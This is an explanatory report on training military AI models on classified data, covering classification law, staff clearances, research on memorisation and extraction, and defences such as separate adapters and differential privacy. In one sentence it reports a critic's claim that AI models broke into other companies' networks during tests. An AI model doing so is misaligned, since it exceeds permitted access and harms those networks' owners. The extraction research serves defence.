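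Secrecy law is a much stronger barrier than any of these. A company could not train the public version of ChatGPT on Secret reports, even if its contract allowed it, because the model might then output their contents to people without clearances.

What engineers learn on the project is harder to contain. An engineer might learn that three passes through the data work better than one, which isn't secret and is just as useful for a commercial model. She might also learn that the model keeps mistaking inflatable decoys for missile launchers. That would presumably be classified, since an enemy who knew it could use more decoys. Other lessons are harder to judge. "The model needs more submarine recordings" is a technical remark that also hints at a gap in what the Pentagon has collected.

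The engineer's nondisclosure agreement would protect the classified part of what she knows, but would not stop her from using her general skills at work. The Pentagon wants some knowledge to reach the companies' products. The Intercept reported that the briefings the Pentagon may give under the prototype agreements are meant "to inform development / release of technologies".

### How officials might classify the weights

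Under Executive Order 13526, the government can classify information only if it owns, controls or produced the information, or if someone else produced it for the government. A company's original weights normally meet none of these conditions, so the company can keep selling the model even while a copy is in a classified data center. The government could classify a copy trained on secret reports, because it controls that copy and the copy may contain information from the reports.

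The order defines derivative classification to include "generating in new form" information that is already classified. It defines a document as recorded information in any medium, so a file of model weights could count. Whether training on classified reports generates them in a new form is debatable. Models can repeat some of their training text word for word, which suggests that it does, but many reports may leave no recoverable trace.

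Officials would probably classify the whole model anyway, because releasing a model that contains secrets would do far more harm than classifying one that doesn't. The order forbids classifying information when there is significant doubt about the need to, but the reports are already classified, and the only doubt is how much of them the model retains. *Securing Sensitive AI*, an article by Everforth ECS, a contractor with a commercial interest in the subject, states without qualification that models trained on sensitive data inherit its classification.

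The rules for marking classified documents fit AI models badly. Federal regulations (eCFR) require a contractor who creates a document from several classified sources to list them all and use the declassification date that keeps the document secret longest. Under these rules, a model trained on 10,000 classified reports would need a list of all 10,000. If one report were due for declassification in 2051 and the rest in 2036, the model would stay classified until 2051.

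Officials could also use the rule on compilations to classify a model trained entirely on unclassified material. Suppose an agency collects shipping records, commercial photographs of Cape Orlan and public orders for spare parts. No single item reveals when the radar is off, but a model trained on all of them might predict it. If that prediction met the order's standards for classification, the model might too. In principle, even the Pentagon's planned test on unclassified data could produce a classified model.

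Official guidance is limited. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system, issued a notice on AI on 30 March, thirteen days after O'Donnell's article (ISOO, 2026). Under the notice, staff may not enter classified information into an AI system that is connected to the internet or to any environment not accredited for such information. Otherwise, agencies must apply the existing rules, and ISOO advises them to consult their technical and classification staff together.

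ISOO distinguishes "open" systems, which may learn from what users enter, from "closed" ones, which change only when developers change them. A military model that engineers fine-tune twice a year and otherwise leave unchanged would be closed, even if they had trained it on thousands of secret reports. The distinction therefore helps with the risk from users' questions but not with the information already in the weights, and ISOO's notice does not cover how to classify the weights. The Pentagon could set the markings for each project's weights, checkpoints and test scores in a classification guide.

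Even if a company's contract gave it every right in the fine-tuned weights, it therefore could not copy them to its own offices or sell them to another customer, and its chief executive might not have permission to use the model. The rights would still have some value, since the company could charge for the model's use and object if the Pentagon gave the weights to a competitor. Trope includes such a transfer among the risks that AI companies might ask their lawyers about.

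### Which company staff could see the data

Before an employee of an AI company could read a Secret report, the government would have to approve both the employee and the company. The company would need a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that it can trust the company with classified work. Under part 117 of title 32 of the federal regulations, a government agency or a contractor that already has a facility clearance must sponsor the company for one. The company's most senior managers also need clearances, and the government examines whether foreign owners or investors could influence it.

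Trope writes that getting a clearance takes many months, sometimes more than a year, which keeps many newcomers from bidding. Anthropic's facility clearance was at the Top Secret level. A company needs further approval to store classified files in its own offices, but under the Pentagon's plan the files would stay in the data center.

The employee also needs a personal clearance. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can get one, which excludes many of the researchers at American AI companies. Need-to-know rules would narrow access further. Say a company has 50 cleared engineers and assigns six of them to a model that assesses bomb damage. All six might know the format of the reports and track the model's error during training. If one batch of data caused a fault, a single engineer might get permission to read only the 40 reports in that batch.

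GSA's June proposal takes a similar approach to ordinary government data. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) describe its rules as "eyes off" and note that the rules would bind a model's developer even if another company held the contract. PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* mentions automated processing that restricts human access. How far the Pentagon could limit human access depends on the task.

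| Task | Does someone need to read the data? | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Install and test the training software | No, invented reports in the same format are enough | Company engineers |
| Remove duplicates and convert files | Only when the software fails | Software, with government staff checking failures |
| Label examples and write model answers | Yes | Government analysts |
| Watch speed, memory use and error | No | Company engineers, from numbers alone |
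| Find out why a batch caused a fault | Sometimes | Government engineers, or a cleared company engineer if they can't |
| Check the model's answers | Yes, and the answers may be classified too | Government analysts, with software for questions that have one right answer |
| Find out why a safety filter blocked a request | Usually | Cleared staff who know the filter |

Company engineers would have the strongest case for seeing raw data when explaining a fault or a blocked request requires understanding both what a report means and how the model works. A government analyst could instead read the reports and describe them to an engineer in general terms, but that is slow, and the analyst may leave out the detail the engineer needs.

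Keeping company staff away from the data would also give more government staff access to the company's secrets. If government employees ran the training, they would need the weights and probably the company's training software. Even if encryption kept them from copying the weights, they would learn a lot about how the company trains its models.

The government would also need enough people who can do this work. In his June memorandum, Trump told agencies to use special hiring and pay rules to attract AI specialists, and ordered the creation of a "strategic reserve" of outside experts to help with national security. Many of those experts would presumably come from the same few companies.

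### The dispute over company involvement

The people who built a model are often the best at finding its faults. If fine-tuning makes a model stop refusing dangerous requests, the engineers who trained the refusals are the most likely to know how to restore them. OpenAI also counts on its cleared staff to help uphold the limits in its agreement. A company with no staff inside depends on what others tell it. After the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic employee asked someone at Palantir about the Pentagon's use of Claude, according to Trope. Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, The Intercept reported.

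But a company employee in the data center would have little power to enforce anything. Suppose she discovers that the Pentagon is using the model for mass surveillance of Americans. She could object, but under the June memorandum her company must not be able to switch the system off. The memorandum also generally requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. What she saw would probably be classified, so she could not tell a journalist, or even her own manager unless he had clearance and a need to know. She could still go to an inspector general, who can receive classified complaints.

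Critics think the companies are already too close to the military. Goodfriend told The Intercept that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She doubted the firm limits that Anthropic and OpenAI proclaimed because, she said, they were still proclaiming them long after they had signed contracts to develop autonomous systems.

Khlaaf questioned whether OpenAI and Anthropic were fit to help build safeguards, since both had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests. She also said that their risk forecasts offered little evidence and emphasised dangers that suited their interests, such as an AI arms race. She wants independent experts to assess the risks instead.

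The companies also have a growing financial interest in defence policy. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that nine AI companies with defence business had increased their spending on defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. From 2022 to 2024, the companies and their employees increased their donations to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60 percent. This spending is a reason not to let a company decide alone whether its model is safe to use, although the sums are still modest compared with what the largest defence contractors spend and don't show that any engineer has misjudged a model.

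The Pentagon could accept much of the criticism and still employ the companies' experts if company engineers found and fixed faults while government testers with no stake in the contract decided whether to release the model. The June memorandum helps a little by requiring the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence to draw up standard methods for testing AI. Dividing the work this way would not fully satisfy Khlaaf, because the testers would work for the government that wants to use the model, and outsiders could not check their results.

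Toh and Mullins want the government to go further and rebuild its own ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI, especially the training data. They would still let the military buy commercial technology. For classified training, this would mean that government staff prepare the data, run most of the tests and keep the records of what went into each model, so that the Pentagon could change suppliers without starting again. Toh and Mullins accept that building this expertise would be inefficient and expensive at first.

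## The warning that a trained model could reveal secrets

Anyone with access to a model trained on a classified report could receive answers that draw on it, even if no company engineer had read the report. Aalok Mehta, whom O'Donnell interviewed in March 2026, warned that if several parts of the Pentagon shared a model, it might reveal an operative's name to an office with no right to know it. He was less worried about leaks to the internet or back to the company, and thought the Pentagon could keep these very unlikely.

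Guards, locked rooms and isolated networks can keep a model's weights and answers away from outsiders, but they can't stop the model from revealing secrets to a cleared user who asks it a question.

Two former CIA analysts, Emily Harding and Brian Raymond, made similar points in April. Harding described the "Catch-22" of a model that has either been fed too much information or can't do its job. Raymond told German that if every analyst's assistant were trained on all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". Unlike Harding and Mehta, Raymond has a related product to sell. His company prepares files for retrieval systems, the main alternative to training, which gives him a commercial interest in this warning.

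German went further and wrote that the right prompts could make a model reveal the contents of any confidential file used in training. Research supports the warning, but not the claim that any file could be revealed. Models memorise some of their training data, but the methods researchers have tried can't recover most of the training data.

### How much models memorise

Researchers usually test memorisation by giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and checking how it continues. Under the common definition, used in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025), the model has memorised the passage if it reproduces the rest exactly while always choosing the most likely next word. The memorisation rate is the share of tested passages that the model has memorised.

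Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did much of the early work. In 2019 they planted made-up secrets, known as canaries, in training data and measured how strongly a model favoured them. In 2021 they recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages, some of them rare or sensitive, from a language model using only its answers. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts this work and later studies, in which other researchers recovered training text from commercial models despite their safety training and reconstructed some copyrighted books almost completely from models with public weights.

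Larger models generally memorise more. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that each doubling of a model's size adds roughly the same amount to its memorisation rate. But model families differ widely, and OLMo 3 models memorised less than OLMo 2 models of the same size. Larger models can also memorise a passage after fewer repetitions, according to the literature review in *FictionalQA* (2025). Still, the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) notes that models reproduce repeated text much less often than perfect memorisation would predict.

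Those findings mostly concern pre-training, which uses huge amounts of mixed text. The Pentagon would more likely fine-tune a finished model. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested fine-tuned models in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They trained adapters for four small models, with one to two billion weights each, on about 75,000 ordinary examples plus passages that ended in an email address or phone number. Some passages appeared once and others up to 50 times. They then gave each model the text before the address or number and checked whether the answer contained it.

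In one experiment they used the same 50 passages at every level of repetition, with the model Gemma 2:

| Times each passage appeared in the data | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of addresses and numbers recovered | 0% | 36% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

In other models, the rise came at different numbers of repetitions. In the main experiment, a Llama model revealed 16 percent at five repetitions and 64 percent at ten. Gemma 3 revealed almost nothing at ten, but 62 percent at 50. Training went through the data three times, so a passage that appeared 50 times in the data came up 150 times in training.

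This was a demanding test because part of the training taught the models to find and output personal details. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) looked at names that models were not trained to output. The researchers fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up care plans. Patients' and doctors' names could appear in the text the models read, but not in the plans they learned to write.

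Some names leaked anyway, though not many. Given only the text before a name, the smallest Llama model completed one name correctly, both before and after fine-tuning. When it also got a small hint about the name, fine-tuning raised the number of correct completions from 25 to 91, but they covered only 15 different names both before and after. For models with 8 to 12 billion weights, fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number of names recovered, and sometimes reduced it.

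Szep and colleagues also found that the number of times a name appeared explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model reproduced it. The two studies repeated different things, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the experiment on email addresses. Noor and colleagues repeated a whole passage and rewarded the model for completing it. In the hospital data, names recurred in different documents and were irrelevant to the task. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger.

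A source who appears in 400 intelligence reports could fall under either pattern. The email experiment is more relevant if the reports repeat a standard paragraph about the source, while the hospital study is more relevant if the name is only in a header and the model learns to assess bomb damage. Removing duplicate passages would help in the first case, and it often also improves the model.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparable figure for whole documents. The researchers tested a seven-billion-weight model on 10,000 mathematical documents that had been used three times in its training. They gave it the first 32 tokens of each document and generated ten continuations. The model produced close copies of 1.6 percent of the documents, or about 160. A model that had never been trained on them produced close copies of 0.1 percent, because some texts are predictable.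 When the researchers deliberately overtrained a model on a small collection for 100 passes, the rate reached 60 percent.

### From public text to classified reports

All of these studies used small or medium-sized models and public, synthetic or medical data. Nobody has published such a test on a leading commercial model fine-tuned on classified reports. The Pentagon's plan differs from the studies in several ways that affect how far their results apply.

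The tests assume that the person asking already has the text just before the secret. That is realistic inside an intelligence agency, though it would be a strong assumption about a stranger on the internet. Agencies sometimes circulate a report with the source's name removed, and anyone who has that version has the context the tests supply. Szep and colleagues made a similar assumption about anonymised medical records.

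On the other hand, tests on short names can exaggerate memorisation, because a model may guess a common name correctly. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) found that up to 90 percent of the short names and similar terms that models appeared to have memorised did not count as memorised under its stricter measure. Guesswork would explain some correct surnames in the hospital study, but if a model output a random code name or the exact maintenance hours of the invented radar at Cape Orlan, those details would almost certainly have come from the training data.

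Exact-match tests, the usual way to check for memorisation, can also miss leaks. They would not flag an answer that the Cape Orlan radar is "off early on Thursdays", but that answer would still be Secret because the classification rules cover paraphrases.

The standard of success is different too. A rate of 1.6 percent may be acceptable to a publisher, while one recovered name can get a source killed. Suppose a model is trained on reports that name 1,000 sources, and each name independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being recoverable. The chance that at least one is recoverable is

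1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

A wrong answer can also do harm. If an analyst without access asks who the source at Cape Orlan is and the model invents a plausible name, she has no way to check it, and a real person with that name might come under suspicion. Security staff would have to investigate whether the model had revealed the source's name or made one up.

Mehta's warning is therefore justified, although the size of the risk is uncertain. An unprotected model trained on a large collection of reports would probably retain some recoverable secrets, and engineers couldn't reliably identify them in advance. Noor and colleagues compared three statistical measures of how strongly an example had influenced a model, and none consistently predicted which addresses the model would reveal.

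### A separate model for each group of users

The most obvious defence is to train each model only on data that all its users are allowed to see. A model can't reveal a report it wasn't trained on. If everyone belonged to exactly one compartment, ten compartments would need ten models.

People often belong to several, however. With three compartments A, B and C, a person might have access to A, B, C, AB, AC, BC or ABC, which makes seven combinations. In general, each compartment is either included or left out, so n compartments allow 2ⁿ combinations, minus the empty one:

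2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023

At 400 gigabytes each, 1,023 copies of a 200-billion-weight model would take up about 409 terabytes. Adapters would need far less storage, but the training would still add up. Each compartment belongs to 512 of the 1,023 combinations. If each held 20,000 training examples, and training on 20,000 examples took 16 chips two and a half hours, the total would be

10 × 512 × 2.5 hours = 12,800 hours

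Training the adapters would take about 533 days, and the commercial model they are for might be out of date within three months. More chips would shorten the training, but each adapter would also need testers with access to every compartment it covers. An eleventh compartment would roughly double the number of combinations, to 2,047.

In practice, nobody would need most of these combinations. If the staff had 40 different sets of permissions, covering three compartments each on average, the same calculation gives 300 hours, or less than two weeks. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) also expect real organisations to use far fewer combinations than the maximum in *Permissioned LLMs*, a study of this problem that includes government clearance levels as an example. Training a separate adapter for each common combination may therefore be practical, even though training one for every possible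 combination is not.

Separation also reduces accuracy, because each model learns from less data. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2024) tested this with recipes and film reviews as stand-ins for restricted documents. It measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On recipes, a model trained on everything scored 15.6, while models trained separately on each type of dish averaged 27.9. These models were very small and of an old design. A modern model would probably lose less accuracy because it already handles English well.

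### One adapter for each compartment

Ten adapters would be enough if the system could combine them as needed. A planner with access to compartments 2, 5 and 7 would get the base model plus only those three adapters.

In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained a separate adapter on each of 21 websites and measured how well four models completed documents from those sites. Software chose the most relevant adapters for each document. The table shows perplexity, so lower values are better.

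| Base model | Correct adapter off limits | One adapter | Two adapters mixed | Three adapters mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 16.1 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma | 68.0 | 3.1 | 588 | 1,456 |
| Llama 2 | 15.2 | 2.4 | 19.5 | 25.8 |
| Mistral | 28.2 | 1.9 | 34.8 | 43.0 |

Restricting access worked, since all four models did much worse on the restricted documents without the right adapter. But combining adapters failed, because mixing two gave worse results for three of the four models than blocking the correct one altogether.

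Jayaraman and colleagues had the same difficulty with ten subject areas, such as art and geography, in place of compartments. They tried three approaches for users with access to several areas:

- **Switching on several adapters at once.** The adapters interfered with each other, and performance collapsed beyond two areas.
- **Merging adapters into one beforehand.** This held up somewhat better, but got worse with each adapter added.
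- **Training a new adapter on the combined data.** This worked best, and brought back the problem of 1,023 combinations.

When the researchers trained the Llama model on combined data from two areas, its share of correct answers was 59 percentage points higher with the right adapter than with a wrong one. When they merged adapters instead, the gap was 18 points. They concluded that their methods do not scale beyond a handful of areas and do not support deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps. The US classification system has roughly that structure.

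One possible explanation was that the adapters' changes to the weights overlapped. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) tried a merging method designed to account for the direction of each adapter's changes. It did no better than simple averaging on combinations of two or three subject areas. They suspect that the adapters interfere with each other later, as the model processes the text, when keeping their weights apart doesn't help. Their results vary too much between tests to show exactly how much merging reduces accuracy, but they give no sign of a solution.

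The best results come from larger modules. Shi and colleagues started with a public model of seven billion weights and trained a separate module on each of seven collections standing in for private data. During training, each module ran alongside a frozen copy of the public model, which made the modules compatible without anyone pooling the data. The combined model averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier way of combining models. Operators can leave out a module for any user, so that its data has no influence on that user's answers. When the researchers removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news but did about as well on most other tasks.

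This is encouraging for the Pentagon, with some reservations. In a smaller comparison, ordinary training on all the data together scored 51.5 and the modular version scored 47.8. The modules are also much bigger than adapters. Each one added more than half as many weights as the original model had, and the full model had 37 billion. The separate collections covered subjects such as news, code and mathematics, which overlap less than intelligence compartments about the same country.

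The software that chooses which adapter or module to use can also leak if engineers train it on data from several compartments. *SEQR* (2025) avoids this by choosing adapters without such training. *AC-LoRA* chooses them based on the user's permissions and how closely the question resembles the documents used to train each adapter.

A cruder workaround would be to put the planner's question to each of the three adapters in turn, then have the base model summarise their answers. The adapters would not interfere with one another, but the summary could miss a pattern that is visible only when the underlying reports are together.

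Ten adapters can keep ten compartments apart, but tests do not yet show that small adapters can serve people who belong to several compartments. Even perfect separation would not enforce need-to-know within a compartment, because everyone using its adapter could get anything the adapter has memorised.

### Two models that check each other

Segal and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of training on everything. They divided the restricted documents into two groups that share no secrets and trained a model on each. For each possible next word in an answer, the system uses roughly the lower of the two models' probabilities.

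Suppose the next words should be the name of the technician at Cape Orlan. The model trained on those reports gives the name a probability of 90 percent, but the other model gives it 0.01 percent, so the system is very unlikely to write it. Both models give ordinary words similar probabilities, so the answer still reads normally. For a user admitted to the Cape Orlan compartment, the engineers train the other model on those reports too, and the system can then write the name.

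On recipes, this system scored a perplexity of 16.9, close to the 15.6 of a single unprotected model. The researchers also planted a phrase of seven random words 30 times in each restricted collection. The unprotected model gave only about one in 23,000 comparable phrases a higher probability than the planted one. For the two-model system, the figure was about one in seven, far too weak a preference to give the phrase away.

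The method doubles the computing needed for each answer, and the tests used models with only 117 million weights. It also works only if the two groups have no secrets in common. A source who reports on both Iranian missiles and Russian arms sales could appear in both groups, and then neither model would block the name. Someone with access to all the compartments would have to find such overlaps before training.

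### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect a model. In the usual version, engineers cap each example's influence on each update to the weights, then add random noise. The noise hides whether a particular record was in the data at all. The guarantee takes this form:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy and more noise, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. Noor and colleagues used ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, which gives good protection to a name in one report. Since e⁵ is about 148, a name with a one in a million chance of appearing without the report could have at most about a 158 in a million chance with it.

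The guarantee weakens quickly if the name is in several reports. With two reports, the effective ε doubles to 10, and the limit rises to about 2 percent. With three, the limit exceeds 100 percent and so guarantees nothing. Segal and colleagues object more generally that differential privacy suits secrets in one or a few records, whereas a compartment may contain thousands of documents on the same subject.

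The protection was stronger in practice than the guarantee. Noor and colleagues made 9,600 attempts across four models trained with noise and recovered nothing, even from passages repeated 50 times, though they caution that stronger attacks might succeed. Capping each example's influence without adding noise was much less reliable. It delayed leaks in some models but increased them in Gemma 3 from 62 to 83 percent at 50 repetitions.

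Adding noise made the models less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 81 percent with capping alone to 47 percent with noise, and Gemma 2's fell from 86 to 74 percent. A third model ended up at 32 percent, no better than guessing among three answers. A larger model or more data might reduce the drop, but an analyst would be unlikely to want an assistant whose basic reasoning had become that much worse.

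Jayaraman and colleagues reject differential privacy for access control because a rule about who may read a document is absolute, while differential privacy only makes a leak less likely. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues recommend it for adapters in high-security settings because separation alone did not hide which data had trained them. The two positions are compatible, since separate adapters could enforce the boundaries between compartments and differential privacy could reduce leaks among people inside each one.

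### Removing names, filtering answers and unlearning

Removing names before training is cheaper, and it addresses Mehta's example directly. Software can find many names but will miss some because names, unlike phone numbers, have no fixed format. Szep and colleagues combined search patterns, a language model and manual checks to label the personal details in their hospital records. If 10,000 reports each contained three sensitive names and the software caught 99 percent of them, 300 names would remain in the training data.

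Removing the name may not hide the person either, since a phrase like "a technician at the Cape Orlan station who has worked nights since March" could still identify someone. In many reports, the secret is the content itself. Engineers could delete the radar's maintenance hours, but then the model would learn nothing about them, and the engineers might as well leave out the report.

An output filter checks the model's answer after the model has written it. It could block any answer that contains a name from a list of protected sources, but that list would itself be highly sensitive. The filter would also block harmless answers about other people with the same name, and miss misspelled names and descriptions that identify a source without naming them. A filter based on another language model could catch more, though not everything. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*,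 Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) demonstrated attacks on business AI assistants and concluded that output filters, cleaned-up prompts and privacy methods in training all offer only probabilistic protection.

Engineers can also train the model to refuse people without permission. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues add a subtle, user-specific signal to each question and train the model to give sensitive answers only when the signal shows permission. After fine-tuning, the models in *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026) became much better at refusing malicious or lying users, but less accurate when the request came from a supervisor. Both methods leave the secrets in the model's weights. Jayaraman and colleagues found that simply instructing a model to respect permissions was ineffective.

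Unlearning tries to make a trained model less likely to produce certain information, without retraining it from scratch. In the hospital study, unlearning and a related method, which trains the model to prefer text with the names masked, balanced privacy and usefulness more consistently than differential privacy did, and trained faster. But differential privacy did best on one measure, cutting the number of names the model revealed from the discharge summaries by more than 60 percent. Combining differential privacy with the masking method did not bring the advantages of both.

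The researchers ran unlearning on one set of names and tested it on others, so the improvement suggests that the model had become less likely to complete names in general, rather than that particular names had been removed from its weights. That is ideal for a hospital but could be a nuisance for an intelligence agency, because analysts who are allowed to see a name often need it.

Unlearning also requires a list of what to remove, and failing to recover a secret afterwards does not prove that the model no longer contains it. Adapters make removal more certain. If an agency withdraws a report, engineers can discard the one adapter trained on it and train a replacement on the remaining data. In tests by Fleshman and colleagues, that meant retraining less than 0.1 percent as many weights as the base model had.

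### Training for skills and looking up facts

The safest classified training would teach a model how to do something without giving it much to reveal. Reading imagery is the best example. To recognise a missile launcher under a tarpaulin, a model needs thousands of pictures and correct labels, but not the name of the person who reported the launcher or the date of the next convoy. If its only output is a label chosen from 38 types of object, each answer carries at most

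log₂ 38 ≈ 5.2 bits

of information, about as much as a single letter of the alphabet. A model trained to continue written reports can output whole sentences from them.

A model trained for a narrow task can still learn secrets from its training data. The hospital models learned to write follow-up plans, but they also learned some names from the records. Engineers would need to limit the examples to what the skill requires. For bomb damage, an example could contain just a photograph, the first assessment and the later finding, without a place name, date or source. Even then, a general model that can describe images in words might reveal more than one that only labels them. The skill itself can also be secret, since a model that reliably recognises a new launcher shows that the Pentagon has good pictures of it.

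Facts could then come from retrieval. If an analyst asked about a bridge, the system would find the reports she is allowed to read, and the trained model would interpret them. Segal and colleagues consider retrieval and training complementary, because retrieval alone may not give a model an organisation's terminology or way of writing.

This arrangement still needs strict permissions on both sides. Bhatt and colleagues exploited fine-tuned models and also retrieval systems that did not enforce permissions. They propose that a document be used in training, retrieval or an answer only if every user involved is allowed to see it. Microsoft has built this rule into a product for fine-tuning models on company data. Under the same rule, the Pentagon would train a shared model only on material that all its users are allowed to see. Compartmented reports would stay in the library, or in an adapter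 for the people admitted to that compartment.

The rule would exclude some of the most valuable training data, and some skills can't be separated from secrets. An experienced analyst may have learned that one source exaggerates troop numbers and another is usually right about missiles. Engineers could replace the sources' names with code numbers, but the model could apply the lesson only if new reports used the same numbers. Anyone who could connect a number to a person would also learn what that person had told the agency. If the engineers removed the numbers too, the model could learn that sources sometimes exaggerate, but not which ones.

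## What the Pentagon has announced since May 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no known public confirmation that the Pentagon has approved, funded or begun training commercial language models on classified data. Since the spring it has announced agreements to run more models on its classified networks, added two models to its unclassified portal, replaced most of its use of Claude, and ordered a pilot program in which AI helps classify information. None of these steps required training a model on classified data.

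The lack of a public announcement is only weak evidence that no such training has taken place, because the project might be secret. An office that wanted to train a language model could post its request on a classified website, as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency did for its labelling contract, or announce nothing.

### The May agreements

The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that on the morning of 1 May, the Pentagon named seven companies that would supply AI for classified work: Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the startup Reflection, and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI. The Pentagon later added Oracle as the eighth. The headline left out Google because news of its deal had come out earlier that week.

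The War Department announced that the companies would deploy their "advanced AI capabilities" on IL6 and IL7 networks for "lawful operational use". It expected the models to combine data and help officers understand situations better and make decisions. Models can do all of this without further training, and the announcement does not mention training, fine-tuning or giving the companies any data.

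DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* noted that it was unclear whether all eight were already authorised to run their models on the classified networks, and Pentagon spokespersons did not respond to the site's questions. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that the models could greatly speed up paperwork, such as rigid forms and briefing notes. Commercial models can fill in forms without being trained on classified data.

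The word "capabilities" could include training, however, and the announcement neither permits nor rules out a classified training project. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that it was unclear which products the agreements covered. Nvidia sells chips and software for building AI models, and also publishes language models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent out computing that customers can use for training or inference. Together, the eight companies could supply most of what a classified training project needs, apart from the data.

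Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that the Pentagon had deliberately sought both proprietary and open-source models. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so the Pentagon could fine-tune one on classified data with its own staff or a contractor, and keep the result even if it had a dispute with the original developer. In the plan O'Donnell reported, the AI companies would do the training. Training by the Pentagon or a contractor might be harder for outsiders to notice.

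The full contracts might show what the companies agreed to, but little of their text is public. In a 2 July letter to the Pentagon, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" against misuse. By September, The Intercept's lawsuit had produced only a redacted copy of OpenAI's contract for those networks.

### ChatGPT Mil and Grok

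On 31 August, the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which until then had offered only Google's Gemini. The Pentagon described the ChatGPT version, ChatGPT Mil, as "tailored to warfighter needs", and Vincent later called the portal's models "government-tuned". Readers could easily take these phrases to mean that the models had been trained on classified military data.

Both models are very unlikely to have been trained on classified data. They run at IL5, where no classified information is allowed, and officials would probably treat a model trained on Secret reports as Secret itself. Putting such a model on GenAI.mil would expose those reports through a portal meant for three million people. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon had approved ChatGPT Mil for unclassified work after months of security testing.

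A company can also tailor a service without changing the model's weights. According to Vincent, ChatGPT Mil centres on chat, files, projects and "custom GPTs". A custom GPT is a saved set of instructions, often with reference documents attached. For example, a supply office could attach its manual and add the instruction "use our standard format for fuel requests". Everyone in the office would then get answers in that format from the same model that other offices use.

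Even if OpenAI also fine-tuned the model, it could have done so without classified examples. There is no known link between ChatGPT Mil and the test on unclassified data that the official described to O'Donnell in March. ChatGPT Mil is meant for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration, while the official's example was satellite imagery.

One official who uses GenAI.mil told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed missing connections between programs, such as GenAI.mil not being available in the email inbox, a problem that training a model on classified data would not fix.

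### Replacing Claude

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to others. He said all the work on the Maven Smart System and with Palantir had moved months earlier, and the rest was on track to move by the end of September. He also said Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok "way faster than both". Michael had a reason to describe the change favourably, because the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court.

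When the Pentagon changes suppliers, it loses any training stored in the old model's weights, including Anthropic's fine-tuning of Claude for classified networks. If the Pentagon had trained Claude on classified data, engineers would have had to repeat the work on ChatGPT and Grok. They would also have had to test both models for leaks from scratch, because a different model may memorise different reports.

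The speed of the Maven migration suggests Maven's users relied mainly on Claude's general abilities and the software around the model. But the Pentagon has published no comparison of the models' accuracy on Maven's tasks, so outsiders can't tell whether the switch hurt performance.

Michael's remedy is to use several suppliers at once, which limits the harm if the Pentagon loses one but requires more training runs. If the Pentagon wanted a separately trained version for each of five tasks, and each company released a new model every three months, it would need 5 × 4 = 20 training runs a year with one supplier and 60 with three. It could avoid many of these runs by training a single open model for the few tasks that need it, and using commercial models with retrieval and no further training for everything else.

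Whether Anthropic can return depends partly on two court cases, because the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk under two different laws. In late August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in one case and described the government's evidence as "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the other case and upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The court found "ample support" for the designation, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the defense secretary's job. In April, the court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered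 the case, partly because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's access to AI "during an active military conflict". These details come from *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case and its filings.

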